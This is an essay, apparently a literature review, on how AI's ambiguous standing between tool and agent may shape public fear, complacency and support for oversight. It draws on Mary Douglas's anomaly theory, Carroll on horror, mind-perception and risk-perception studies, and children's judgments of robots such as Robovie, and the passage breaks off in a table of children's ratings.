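# AI between tool and agent: how its unclear category affects perceived risk and support for oversight

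## The question and the terms it needs

People sort most things into tools and agents. They see a tool as having no goals of its own, so they hold its user or maker responsible for what it does. They see an agent as pursuing goals and choosing its own actions. A hammer is a tool, for example, and a dog is an agent. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have features of both. According to an old idea with roots in anthropology, things that fit no category make people uneasy. If this is true of AI, some of the public's fear of it comes from its unclear category rather than from anything it can do. The unclear category might instead make people careless. Either way, it could change how much oversight they want.

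Claude Code, a programming product from Anthropic, shows how mixed the features are. A user types in a goal, and a language model writes, runs and repairs software to reach it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using it to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the account is not neutral. Translating the 535,496 lines of code took eleven days, and Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a full year.

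Much of that job looks like tool use. Sumner chose the goal, decided to convert everything at once instead of piece by piece, and spent about three hours settling how patterns in the old language should map onto the new one. Sumner then tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, parallel copies of the model began to interfere with one another, so Sumner had the instructions changed and started again. Other parts look more like the work of an agent. At its peak the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read as it appeared, and separate copies of it checked every line for mistakes. Sumner's own descriptions fit both categories. One is "I rewrote Bun in Rust" and another is "The Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted."

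The way Anthropic sells and describes the product is just as mixed. Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5, the model behind much of the Bun work, by the token (a fragment of text), much as a utility charges for electricity. The price is $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Code also waits by default for the user to approve each action, but users can switch the approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users do so in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them in over 40%. In another study, Anthropic calls Claude Code "the tool" in one sentence and in the next asks whether people without coding experience can "direct an agent".

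Devin, a coding system from Cognition, is more like an agent. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research recalls giving Devin a task at bedtime, with Fable 5 as the model, and waking to find it still making progress after eight hours. Devin can also monitor a team's chat channel and start on a problem that nobody assigned to it.

The software industry uses the word "agent" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and uses the word for an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Claude Code is an agent in that sense, whatever people think of it. The separate question that matters for psychology is whether people understand it as something with goals and choices.

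A category anomaly is a thing that fits none of people's existing categories, or fits two that are supposed to exclude each other. Category uncertainty is an observer's doubt about which category a thing belongs to. An anomaly need not cause doubt, because a user may feel sure that Claude Code is just software and ignore whatever doesn't fit.

### The claim in four links

The idea that AI's unclear status affects support for oversight is really four claims in a row:

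1. People find AI hard to classify.
2. This difficulty produces a feeling, either unease or false comfort.
3. The feeling changes perceived risk, meaning people's judgment of how likely AI is to harm them, others or future generations.
4. Perceived risk changes support for oversight, meaning approval of rules, inspections, slowdowns or bans.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. For example, people might not find AI hard to classify. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years to draft emails may simply think of it as a tool. Survey averages can mislead here. If half the respondents see a system as a pure tool and half see it as a full agent, the average lands in the middle and looks like doubt, even though no respondent is unsure.

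People might also find AI hard to classify without being bothered by it, just as many aren't bothered that they can't say whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable. Even if AI does make them uneasy, that might not change how risky they think it is. A person can find a robot's face creepy, for example, and still think the robot is harmless.

False comfort is harder to identify than unease. Complacency means less concern or vigilance than a person's own information about a system would justify, and behavior alone rarely settles whether someone is complacent. Claude Code users who approve everything in advance look complacent, but experienced users also interrupt the system more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That seems plausible only up to a point, because interruption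 counts don't measure how many serious errors users missed.

We can't assume that people who see more risk in AI will also support more oversight of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI, contrary to its preregistered prediction. Perhaps people who think a technology is dangerous would rather not leave it to their rivals. People can support military AI and still want strict rules for it, so the finding doesn't rule out a link between perceived risk and support for oversight. It does mean that thinking AI is risky is different from thinking it should be held back, so researchers have to ask about both.

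### What being hard to classify is not

An AI system that is hard to classify often has other properties that could frighten people by themselves. It may seem capable, seem to have a mind, or look human. A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, has no face but plays chess better than the best humans. Sophia, a humanoid robot with a face and gestures, manages only simple conversation. Seeming to have a mind is also distinct from looking human. *Feeling robots and human zombies* suggests that human-looking robots unsettle people because they appear to have a human mind. If so, the face matters only as a sign of a mind, and a text chatbot could have the same effect.

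A study in which people fear a more autonomous AI does not show that they fear an ambiguous one, because extra autonomy might make a system easier to classify as a plain agent. If people fear agents, perceived risk should rise steadily from plain tool to plain agent, with a mixed system in between. If they fear the mixture itself, the mixed system should worry them more than its place between the two would predict, and in a strong case more than either of them.

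### Mind perception

Mind perception is how much mind people attribute to something, regardless of how much it actually has. The usual account comes from a web survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The survey covered thirteen characters: seven living humans (including a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent), a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each version, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen of the questions concerned mental capacities, and six concerned personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers analyzed 2,399 completed surveys.

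They then used factor analysis to find capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next. The capacities fell into two groups. *Experience*, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others, and accounted for 88% of the variation. *Agency*, the capacity to plan and act, included self-control, memory, planning and four others, and accounted for 8%. Most of the variation therefore runs along a single scale from little mind to an adult human mind. The second dimension matters mainly for characters that don't fit this scale, such as God, who was rated high in agency and low in experience.

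Kismet was another odd case because none of the living characters shared its combination of agency and experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) puts its agency in that survey between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience at about the level of a dead person's.

The description of Kismet may have influenced how respondents rated it. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reprints the text they read, in which Kismet "perceives a variety of natural social signals" and delivers "his own signals" back. This wording attributes perception and a gender to the robot before anyone has rated it. The two dimensions are also less distinct than their names suggest. Self-control belongs almost wholly to agency, but consciousness splits nearly evenly between the two. Other researchers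 have proposed models with one, three or five dimensions.

The distinction is still useful because the two dimensions went with different moral judgments. A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). Judgments that a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with its perceived agency (*r* = 0.82) and weakly with its perceived experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Perceived agency therefore bears directly on the line between tools and agents, since people don't punish tools. These correlations are large partly because they compare average ratings for thirteen characters, and averaging removes the disagreement between individual people. They also don't establish what causes what.

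### Risk perception

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, gives the standard account of how the public judges hazards. When people rate many hazards on many qualities, two factors account for most of the differences in their ratings. *Dread* is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal; nuclear weapons score high on it. *Unfamiliarity* is the sense that a hazard is new, hard to observe and slow to show its harm. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation.

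Something can be unfamiliar but easy to classify, as a new vaccine is. If dread drives the wish for regulation, confusion about what AI is may do little to increase support for oversight unless it also makes AI seem out of control.

### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people read a description of an AI system and then answer questions. In one, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) told 254 US adults about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. Half read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and half read that it could not.

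The usual measure of such an effect is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On a 0–100 scale of perceived autonomy, the groups averaged about 75 and 12, with a spread of about 20, so *d* was 3.2. Such a large effect is expected, since the participants had just read how autonomous Corion was. For perceived harm from AI, *d* was 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about the autonomous Corion would give a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect.

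Support for banning advanced kinds of AI barely moved (*d* = 0.12, which chance could easily produce). The experiment can't show that the description raised perceived harm without also raising support for oversight, because the plausible ranges for the two effects mostly overlap. On the seven-point scales, the 95% confidence interval for perceived harm runs from a rise of 0.06 points to a rise of 0.90, and the one for bans runs from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.71. The questions about bans were also not closely related to the story. One concerned a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant.

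Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Pauketat and colleagues later gave Corion autonomy, sentience (the capacity to feel), both or neither. There would be an interaction if sentience raised perceived threat more in an autonomous Corion than in a passive one. The claim about unclear status also predicts an interaction. An experiment could vary whether an assistant acts alone and whether its maker presents it as a tool or as a colleague. If a mismatch between the two bothers people, both the "tool" that acts alone and the "colleague" that never does should worry them more than the sum of the separate effects of autonomy and presentation would predict.

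Corion is imaginary, and Kismet communicated through facial expressions and babbling. Many studies in this field used robots or invented systems like these, and Ladak and colleagues point out that many predate large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Older results may not carry over. Ladak and colleagues had 975 US adults rate 26 entities, including 14 real AI systems. All 14 scored below an ant on agency, whereas Kismet had outranked a chimpanzee in the earlier study. Some of that gap must come from the method, since Ladak and colleagues used rating scales and the Kismet study used paired comparisons.

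Current AI also acts with some independence, which changes what a fearful answer means. The 2007 respondents had only a photograph and a few sentences to go on. Someone who has watched a coding agent work through the night and rates it as riskier than a spreadsheet may be drawing a sensible conclusion from what it did, rather than confusing categories.

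## Why things that fit no category might seem dangerous

The best-known account of how people react to things that fit no category is *Purity and Danger* (1966), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas. The book is about dirt and religious rules of purity, but later writers applied it to technology. Douglas's view was more complicated than the popular version, in which anomalies simply frighten people. She called fear a "false trail" for understanding the religions she studied.

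### Douglas's argument

Douglas points out that shoes, though not dirty in themselves, are dirty on a dining table. Germs explain only part of this, since people avoided dirt long before anyone knew about bacteria. If we set germs aside, we are left with an old definition of dirt as "matter out of place", which requires both an ordering of the world and something that breaks it.

The ordering starts with perception, as people build patterns out of what they see and hear. They keep the cues that fit, tend to reject the ones that clash, and treat ambiguous ones as if they fitted. Once they have a name for a thing, they classify it faster the next time. The longer people use a set of labels, the more they trust it and the more readily they ignore or distort facts that don't fit, so a mild anomaly may well go unnoticed.

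Noticing an anomaly can upset people. Douglas cites a course of experiments that showed medical students how much they left out of even simple observations. One student protested that "you can't have all the world a jelly", and others were openly hostile. But ambiguity can also be funny or enjoyable. Poetry depends on it, and a sculpture is more interesting when it looks equally like a landscape and a reclining nude.

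Societies have less freedom here than individuals. A person can quietly revise a private scheme of categories, but shared categories draw their authority from the fact that other people accept them too. Every classification produces some anomalies, and a culture that never dealt with them would lose its members' confidence. Douglas describes five ways of dealing with them:

1. People can settle on one interpretation. The Nuer, a people of South Sudan, treated "monstrous births" as baby hippopotamuses born to humans by accident, and laid them gently in the river.
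2. They can physically control the anomaly. A rooster that crows at night contradicts the idea that roosters crow at dawn, so someone wrings its neck.
3. They can avoid it. The Book of Leviticus allows people to eat animals that chew the cud and have cloven hooves. A pig has the hooves but doesn't chew the cud, so it is unclean. For Douglas, avoiding such creatures strengthens the definitions that they fail to meet.
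4. They can condemn it as dangerous.
5. They can use it in ritual. The Lele of Congo held the pangolin sacred, a scaly mammal that curls up instead of running from hunters. As the British Academy recounts, Douglas thought this was partly because the animal defied classification.

Only the label "dangerous" has much to do with fear. Douglas agreed that individuals sometimes feel anxious about anomalies, but she thought it would be a mistake to assume that public beliefs develop the way a person's spontaneous reactions do. She thought people call something dangerous partly because they disagree about it, since the label puts the subject "above dispute" and pushes others to conform.

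If that happens with AI, support for oversight could come before perceived risk. People who want AI kept under control would call it dangerous in order to persuade others. A survey that found the two attitudes were correlated wouldn't show which came first.

Douglas supports her argument with well-chosen examples, but she doesn't count the anomalies that each culture simply lived with, so we can't learn from the book how common any of the five responses is. She also expected the pattern to be less consistent in modern societies, where the urge to keep categories tidy applies to "disjointed, separate areas of existence". On that view, someone might object strongly to an AI that writes condolence letters and feel nothing about one that routes parcels.

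### Technology as a monster

The philosopher Martijntje Smits, in *Taming monsters* (2006), applied this kind of thinking to public discomfort with new technology. Smits argues that the discomfort centers on the notion that a technology is unnatural. Smits finds it fairly fruitless to assume, as experts often do, that better information about the technology and its risks will overcome the aversion, and thinks that acting on this assumption often polarizes people further. That makes sense if people are uncomfortable because the technology fits no clear category. For example, accident statistics would not address the objection of someone who dislikes genetically modified corn because it is both a plant and an invention.

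In this approach, a "monster" is an anomaly that fits two opposed categories. Van der Sluijs (2005), in *Uncertainty as a monster in the science-policy interface*, applied the metaphor to how scientists handle uncertainty and distinguished four responses: exorcism, adaptation, embracement and assimilation. These responses also apply readily to a coding system that seems half tool and half agent. Exorcism would mean banning it. Adaptation would mean restricting it until it fits an existing category, for example by making it ask permission before every action, so that it is plainly a tool again. Embracement would mean welcoming it as a marvel. Assimilation would change both the system and the categories, perhaps through a new legal status with its own duties, or through the new mental category that some researchers think people are forming for robots.

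Van der Sluijs saw scientists move between these responses over decades, with one dominating until its limits became obvious. If the public does the same with AI, its unease should fade as it develops categories that fit AI, even while the systems become more capable. If people simply fear capable machines, their unease should grow instead.

An institution can also store an anomaly without deciding what it is or treating it as dangerous. *Making and managing medical anomalies* describes how doctors file symptoms with no known physical cause under "medically unexplained symptoms". The study compares this category to a junk drawer, where puzzles are kept for later science to explain.

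The line between tools and agents may cause more trouble than the line between fruits and vegetables because it affects how people may treat a thing. This explanation draws on Swierstra, van Est and Boenink (2009), whose *Taking Care of the Symbolic Order* is mainly about technology that lets people redesign living things. They argue that people see the world in two ways: as objects to study and fix, or as beings with some independence, whom others should respect. Usually everyone knows which view suits the occasion, and taboos protect the boundary. When people can't agree, as with embryos that some see as "lumps of cells" and others as "tiny people", the dispute runs deep because each view permits different treatment. AI raises a similar problem. An owner may delete a tool at will and is responsible for the damage it does, but both points are less clear with an agent. The unease may therefore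 come from not knowing how to act, in which case a clear rule about who is responsible could relieve it, even if nobody ever settled what AI is.

In *Monsters and the Law* (Culture Unbound, 2026), Nicholae Bobaru sees the same pattern in law, arguing that legal discourse casts AI as monstrous and so marks it for containment or exclusion. Bobaru bases this argument on a reading of novels, films and legal proposals, and doesn't test how people react to AI.

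### Horror needs a threat

The philosopher Noël Carroll, in *The Nature of Horror* (1987), used Douglas's ideas to explain a narrower reaction, which he calls art-horror. This is the emotion that works like *Dracula* aim to produce, as distinct from the horror people feel at a terrorist attack. It requires judging the monster to be both threatening and impure. Threat alone would cause fear, and impurity alone would cause disgust.

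Carroll takes the idea of impurity from Douglas. A thing may seem impure because it falls between categories, belongs to two that contradict each other, is incomplete (a zombie without an arm), or has no definite form. Carroll's examples include robots and haunted houses, which mix the living and the lifeless. Such monsters are "cognitively threatening" as well as physically dangerous, since they violate what everyone thinks they know about the world. Audiences needn't realize this is what bothers them. If Carroll is right about that, researchers can't rely only on asking people whether AI's unclear status frightens them.

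Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people's reactions to a system that fits no category depend on how much harm it could do. A robot vacuum cleaner that seems half alive should strike people as funny or slightly unpleasant. A system that seems half alive and controls a power grid should horrify them more than an ordinary control program with the same access would. An experiment that used only harmless systems could miss this effect.

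Carroll also noticed that many monsters are weak. A severed hand could hardly overpower a six-year-old, yet audiences accept it as unstoppable. Carroll suggests that this is because, as Douglas had claimed, people credit impure things with magical powers. People could likewise overestimate an AI system's abilities because they can't categorize it. Researchers often adjust for perceived capability to see whether ambiguity has its own effect. But if ambiguity frightens people by making a system seem more capable, that adjustment removes the effect they are looking for. A safer method is to tell all participants exactly what the system can do, then vary only how easy it is to classify.

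Carroll's theory does not easily explain monsters that horrify no one. In one fairy tale, a boy meets a three-headed troll and finds it no stranger than the lions he has just passed. Chewbacca, the furry alien in *Star Wars*, is "just one of the guys". Carroll tentatively answers that fairy-tale openings like "Once upon a time" suspend the usual categories. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone can say beforehand which settings suspend the categories. *Still Two Problematic Theses in Carroll's Account of Horror* argues that well-known horror stories contain outright counterexamples to the claim that monsters disgust audiences because they are impure. Carroll replied that such criticisms distort the account or underestimate its resourcefulness. He had described his original research as "admittedly casual" and left more rigorous testing to others.

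### Different groups, different dangers

Douglas later asked why groups worry about different things. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), she and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that nobody can attend to every danger, and that people's social organization guides which ones they select. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis and leprosy, among other things, but worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they could blame on the misconduct of powerful people. In the underlying theory, as Paul Richards and Perri 6 describe it in *Mary Douglas*, the way people organize themselves encourages certain styles of thought, which help to keep the organization going.

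Roughly, the theory is that people in hierarchies worry about disorder, people in competitive markets worry about whatever restricts exchange, and people in egalitarian groups worry about hidden and irreversible harm from large institutions. A civil servant, a startup founder and an environmental campaigner could therefore agree that an AI system is hard to classify but draw different conclusions. The civil servant might worry that no official is responsible for what the system does. The founder might worry more about the regulations it will attract, and the campaigner about the company that owns it.

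So ambiguity may not have a single effect within a country. If it raised perceived risk by 10 points in one group and lowered it by 10 in another group of the same size, the national average wouldn't change. Researchers would have to look at the groups separately and identify them by how people live and work. If they sorted people by their opinions about corporations instead, they would learn very little from finding that the "egalitarians" distrust AI companies.

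People who are used to change may also find anomalies less disturbing. In the lecture *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2001), Douglas describes the planet in C. S. Lewis's novel *Perelandra*, where the land floats and shifts constantly. The inhabitants hop from island to island and take uncertainty for granted, but the visitor from Earth has to learn to live that way. By analogy, programmers whose software changes character every few months may hardly notice an anomaly that disturbs someone who expects machines to keep behaving like machines.

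### Explanations that leave ambiguity out

Three simpler explanations compete with all of this. On each of them, being hard to classify adds nothing.

People may fear things that seem to have goals of their own, because those goals could conflict with theirs. If so, the more agency people see in an AI, the more it should worry them.

People may instead fear AI because of what they think it can do. A program that can find security holes in a bank's software is alarming whether it chose to look for them or a criminal told it to. If this explanation is right, people would worry more about a powerful tool than an incompetent agent.

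Or they may fear for human uniqueness. Many people value reasoning, creativity and conversation as things that only humans do, so a machine that does them well diminishes something they care about. This explanation is easily confused with the anomaly account, since both involve a blurred line between humans and machines. A device that blurred the line between machines and plants would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would be a category anomaly but wouldn't threaten human uniqueness.

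The explanations can also work in sequence. The psychologist Iris Berent, in the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*, argues that people intuitively divide the world into matter, which moves only when something pushes it, and minds, which act for reasons. The voice assistant Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner don't fit this division because they act intelligently without having minds. People can't tolerate the conflict for long, so they attribute an immaterial mind to the machine, and the "faithful servant" turns into a "rebellious menace". On this account, the anomaly leads people to perceive agency, which then causes much of the fear. A researcher who measured only perceived agency and fear would find them rising together and might wrongly conclude that the anomaly played no part.

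Berent looked for the cause of the fear in people's minds partly because AI at the time seemed too weak to justify fears of a takeover. For example, Siri listed McDonald's when asked for restaurants that weren't McDonald's. The argument from weakness is much less persuasive now that AI systems can do jobs like the Bun translation. Berent could still be right about the intuition, but AI's capabilities now explain more of the fear than they could have then.

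### A test with invented numbers

Suppose people rate the agency of four things from 0 to 100, and a calculator scores 0, a chatbot 40, a self-directed AI system 60 and a human 100. They then rate how much they fear each one, also from 0 to 100. The table shows three patterns that might result.

| | Agency | Fear peaks in the middle | Fear rises steadily | Fear rises, then levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
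| Calculator | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chatbot | 40 | 58 | 34 | 48 |
| Self-directed system | 60 | 58 | 46 | 60 |
| Human | 100 | 10 | 70 | 70 |

Anomaly theory, in its strong form, predicts the peak in the middle. The agency account predicts the steady rise. To tell them apart, a researcher can fit the equation

fear = *a* + *b* × agency + *c* × agency²

to the ratings. The last part is the quadratic term, and *c* measures how much the line bends. If *c* is zero, every extra point of agency adds the same amount of fear. If *c* is negative, each extra point adds less than the one before, and eventually the curve turns downward. The turning point is at −*b*/2*c*.

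For the steady rise, *a* is 10, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0. For the peak, *b* is 2 and *c* is −0.02, so the curve peaks at 50, halfway between calculator and human.

A negative *c* isn't enough to support the strong form of the theory. In the last column *b* is 1.2 and *c* is −0.006, which puts the turning point at 100, so fear never falls anywhere on the scale. The chatbot and the self-directed system each score about 14 points above a straight line from calculator to human. That could be a weak effect of ambiguity on top of an effect of agency, or it could equally be that each increase in agency adds less fear than the one before and ambiguity has no effect. The researcher would have to show that fear drops toward the top of the scale, for example by fitting a separate line to the upper half.

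The drop in this example depends entirely on the human row. Without it, the peaked pattern is 10, 58 and 58, which could just as well be leveling off. People might also fear humans less than AI for many reasons unrelated to classification, such as having lived with humans all their lives. A better test would use dozens of systems instead of four and put an artificial system that everyone regards as an agent at the top.

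A deeper problem with the scale is that having a moderate amount of agency is different from being hard to classify. A dog falls somewhere in the middle, but people know what a dog is. Researchers should therefore ask people directly how sure they are about what a system is, then compare those who gave it the same agency score but differ in how sure they are. They could also ask separately how well "tool" and "agent" describe the system. Someone who answers 80 to both sees a contradiction, but might answer 50 on a single scale, which wouldn't show it.

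### What would count against the theory

If anomalies can provoke fear, awe or indifference, then anomaly theory seems to fit any reaction to AI after the fact, so it doesn't predict which one people will have. It can explain fear as condemning an anomaly, enthusiasm as revering one, and indifference as filtering one out.

The objection is fair against the loose version of the theory that people usually apply to AI. It is less damaging if researchers decide in advance how to measure whether people find a system anomalous, without using their emotional reaction as evidence, and predict which reaction will occur and when. Existing theories can guide those predictions. Carroll's account implies that anomaly should produce horror only where there is also a threat, while Douglas and Wildavsky's implies that the reaction depends on the group.

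Indifference is the hardest reaction to interpret, because Douglas expects people to overlook much of what doesn't fit. But a study can detect overlooking. Suppose participants read that an office assistant waits for instructions, belongs to the company like any other software, and last week set itself a new goal. Those who overlooked the new goal should feel confident that the assistant is a tool, and should often fail to remember the goal when asked about it later. Other participants might remember it, say that they can't tell whether the assistant is a tool or an agent, and still react just like people who read about an ordinary program. If most participants did this, even when the assistant could do serious harm, it would count heavily against the theory.

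Researchers could also test this by changing the label. The Nuer knew what to do with a child once they had classified it as a hippopotamus. If an unclear category causes the unease about an assistant, telling half the participants that it belongs to an established class of "delegated systems" with known rules should reduce their unease, even though its abilities stay the same. If the label makes the assistant easier to classify but no less frightening, something else is causing the fear. The researchers would have to check that the label hadn't also changed how much agency or ability people saw in the assistant, or reassured them that someone was in charge.

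### Predictions for complacency and oversight

Complacency follows more directly from Douglas's account of perception than fear does. If that account is right, people who think of an AI system as a tool would interpret its odd behavior as a tool's until the mismatch became obvious. The users most certain that it is a tool would be the least vigilant, and months of trouble-free use would make them worse at noticing an action nobody asked for. Someone still unsure what the system is might watch it more closely.

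The rival accounts predict complacency under different conditions than Douglas's does. If fear follows perceived agency, people should be careless with any system that seems to lack goals, however sure they are of its category. If it follows perceived capability, they should be careless with systems whose abilities they underestimate. An experiment could compare users who believe the same things about a system's agency and abilities but differ in how certain they are of its category. Researchers would plant an unrequested action in the system's activity log and count how many users in each group notice it. If certainty made no difference, the result would count against Douglas's explanation of complacency.

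The accounts differ more in the kind of oversight they predict people will want than in the amount. People bothered by the anomaly itself should favor rules that restore the line between tools and agents, such as requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines or banning human names for them. People who fear agency should care more about limits on what a system may do without approval. People who fear capability should support safety testing and restrictions on the most powerful systems, including those that are plainly tools. People who want to protect human uniqueness should want to reserve certain work for humans, such as judging criminal cases or writing novels.

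A survey that asks only whether the government should regulate AI can't distinguish these four groups, because all of them might answer yes. But anomaly theory doesn't imply that they would. Someone who resolves the anomaly by deciding that AI is just another tool may conclude that existing product-safety law is enough, and someone who embraces AI as a marvel may want no new rules.

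## How people classify AI: interviews, ratings and metaphors

The argument that AI's unclear status affects support for oversight starts with the claim that people find AI hard to classify. In much of the research on this claim, researchers asked people whether a robot is alive rather than whether it is a tool or an agent. These are different questions, since someone may be certain that a coding assistant isn't alive and still not know whether it has goals.

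### A third category

The psychologists Peter Kahn and Rachel Severson, with various colleagues, have proposed the new ontological category hypothesis. An ontological category is a basic kind of thing, such as a living being or an artifact, and they suggest that children who grow up with lifelike machines will come to see them as a basic kind of their own, neither alive nor not alive. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) compares such a machine to an orange object. Asked whether the object is red or yellow, a sensible person might answer neither, or both, because mixing the two colors has produced a new one.

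If the hypothesis is right, AI is an anomaly only for people who lack the third category, much as orange would be for someone who had only the categories red and yellow. Any unease about AI's status should then fade as younger generations replace these people.

Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, list five kinds of evidence that the hypothesis would need. People's descriptions of robots would have to cut across the old categories, and those descriptions would have to be sincere. People would also have to see a robot's abilities as doing the same job as human ones but working differently, much as a fish's gills do the job of a nose. Children would have to keep these views as they grow up, and later generations, who meet better robots, should hold them more strongly.

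Several studies used AIBO, a robot dog that cost about $1,500 and learned from how people treated it. Severson and Carlson report that among preschoolers who played with it, 25% took it to be animate and 66% credited it with mental states, social rapport and moral standing. In a study of 7- to 15-year-olds, 21% said it was alive, 74% said it could have feelings and 83% said it could be their friend. So at least 53% thought it could have feelings but did not say it was alive. In the same study, 90% said it would be wrong to destroy the dog, but as Kahn and colleagues point out, a child might also object to destroying an expensive computer just because it would be a waste.

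Their own study tried to avoid this problem. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn and put it in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and said it was scared of the dark. A 50-minute interview followed.

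When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% wouldn't choose. One of them said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." Most thought it was intelligent (79%), and most thought it had feelings (60%).

The moral questions bear more directly on whether children saw Robovie as a tool or an agent. Every child said it was fine to put a broom in a closet, 98% said it was wrong to put a person in one, and 54% said it was wrong to put Robovie in one. Yet only 14% said that a person could not own Robovie, and only 11% said that a person could not sell it. Many of these children thought of Robovie both as property and as something people can treat unfairly. This is one of the clearest cases of mixed status in the research, and the children don't seem to have found it frightening, since 84% said they might like to spend time with Robovie if they were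 lonely.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. Robovie told the children that it had feelings shortly before the interviewer asked whether it did. It was also controlled by a hidden person, though 81% of the children rejected that possibility when the interviewer suggested it. The children were therefore judging a machine more capable than any autonomous robot of the time, which may make their answers more relevant to current AI than most results from 2012.

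### Sincere belief or pretending

The participants in these studies may not have been confused about what a robot is. People talk to a robot as they would to a person while knowing that it is a machine. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* proposes that they do this because they treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, much as a theater audience gets involved in King Lear's life without trying to intervene in the play. Kahn and colleagues discuss an earlier version of the idea, from the psychologist Herbert Clark.

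If this is right, the first link does not hold for social robots, because the spectator has two clear categories, the machine and the character it plays, and neither is an anomaly.

Severson and Carlson think it is a real possibility that children are pretending about robots, but see reasons to doubt it. A child who pretends that a broom is a horse decides what the horse does. A robot's personality is built in, so the child has much less to invent. Kahn and colleagues add that Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel their touch. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but not about the robot.

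It is harder to tell how adults classify machines. In experiments by the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues, which Severson and Carlson summarize, adults rated a computer tutor more politely when the tutor asked for the rating than when they filled in a paper form. Yet the same adults denied that it made sense to attribute human traits to computers. Researchers often say that such people attribute mental states to a machine without committing to the view that it really has them. Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, argues that on a plausible reading of those terms, it isn't clear how anyone could do that.

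The theater comparison also works less well for AI systems that take actions. An actor playing Lear only pretends to give away a kingdom, but when a coding agent deletes a file, the file is actually deleted. Even users who treat the agent's friendly tone as a performance still have to decide what explains the deletion.

### What a thing is and what moves it

Weisman (2022) raises a different objection in *Extraordinary entities*, accepting that people sincerely find robots hard to classify but arguing that this is not unusual. Plants, germs and spirits also straddle the line between animate and inanimate. Young children have trouble classifying plants. Viruses reproduce and evolve but are inert on their own, and ghosts act on purpose but are by definition no longer alive. People lived with all of these long before they had robots. Weisman concludes that the line was never sharp, so robots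 needn't be the start of an unprecedented change in how people think.

The objection also weakens the popular version of anomaly theory, in which straddling the line between animate and inanimate is enough to cause unease. Houseplants straddle that line, but people don't find them unsettling. Weisman does allow that robots seem animate in some respects and inanimate in others, whereas plants, germs and spirits may be neither. Anomalies that fit two opposed categories could be more disturbing than those that fit none, but this research doesn't test that.

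Weisman then separates two questions that people have to answer about anything they meet: what kind of thing it is and which causes act on it. Gravity acts on both a billiard ball and a person, but illness, goals and friendships also act on the person, and a full explanation of what someone does may need all of them. On Weisman's reading of the research, adults explain robots mainly by psychological causes such as goals and memory, and children add social ones such as relationships. Only the youngest children bring in biology. So a robot is odd because it has purposes but no body that gets hungry or sick. Weisman adds that someone facing a robot probably needs to know what it will do next more urgently than whether it is animate.

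The distinction between tools and agents is largely about what causes their behavior. A programmer can be sure that Claude Code is software and also sure that it made its last edit because it was trying to make a test pass. These answers could look contradictory in an interview study, because an interviewer would record a tool after asking only what kind of thing Claude Code is, but an agent after asking only why it made the edit.

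Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022), in *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations*, give some idea of what such a combined view looks like. They showed 143 US children aged 7 to 11 pictures of nine kinds of thing and had them tick the ones that could grow, learn, feel sad and so on. Five questions each covered biology, intelligence and psychology, so every score runs from 0 to 5. These are the averages for six of the nine:

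| | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Computers | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
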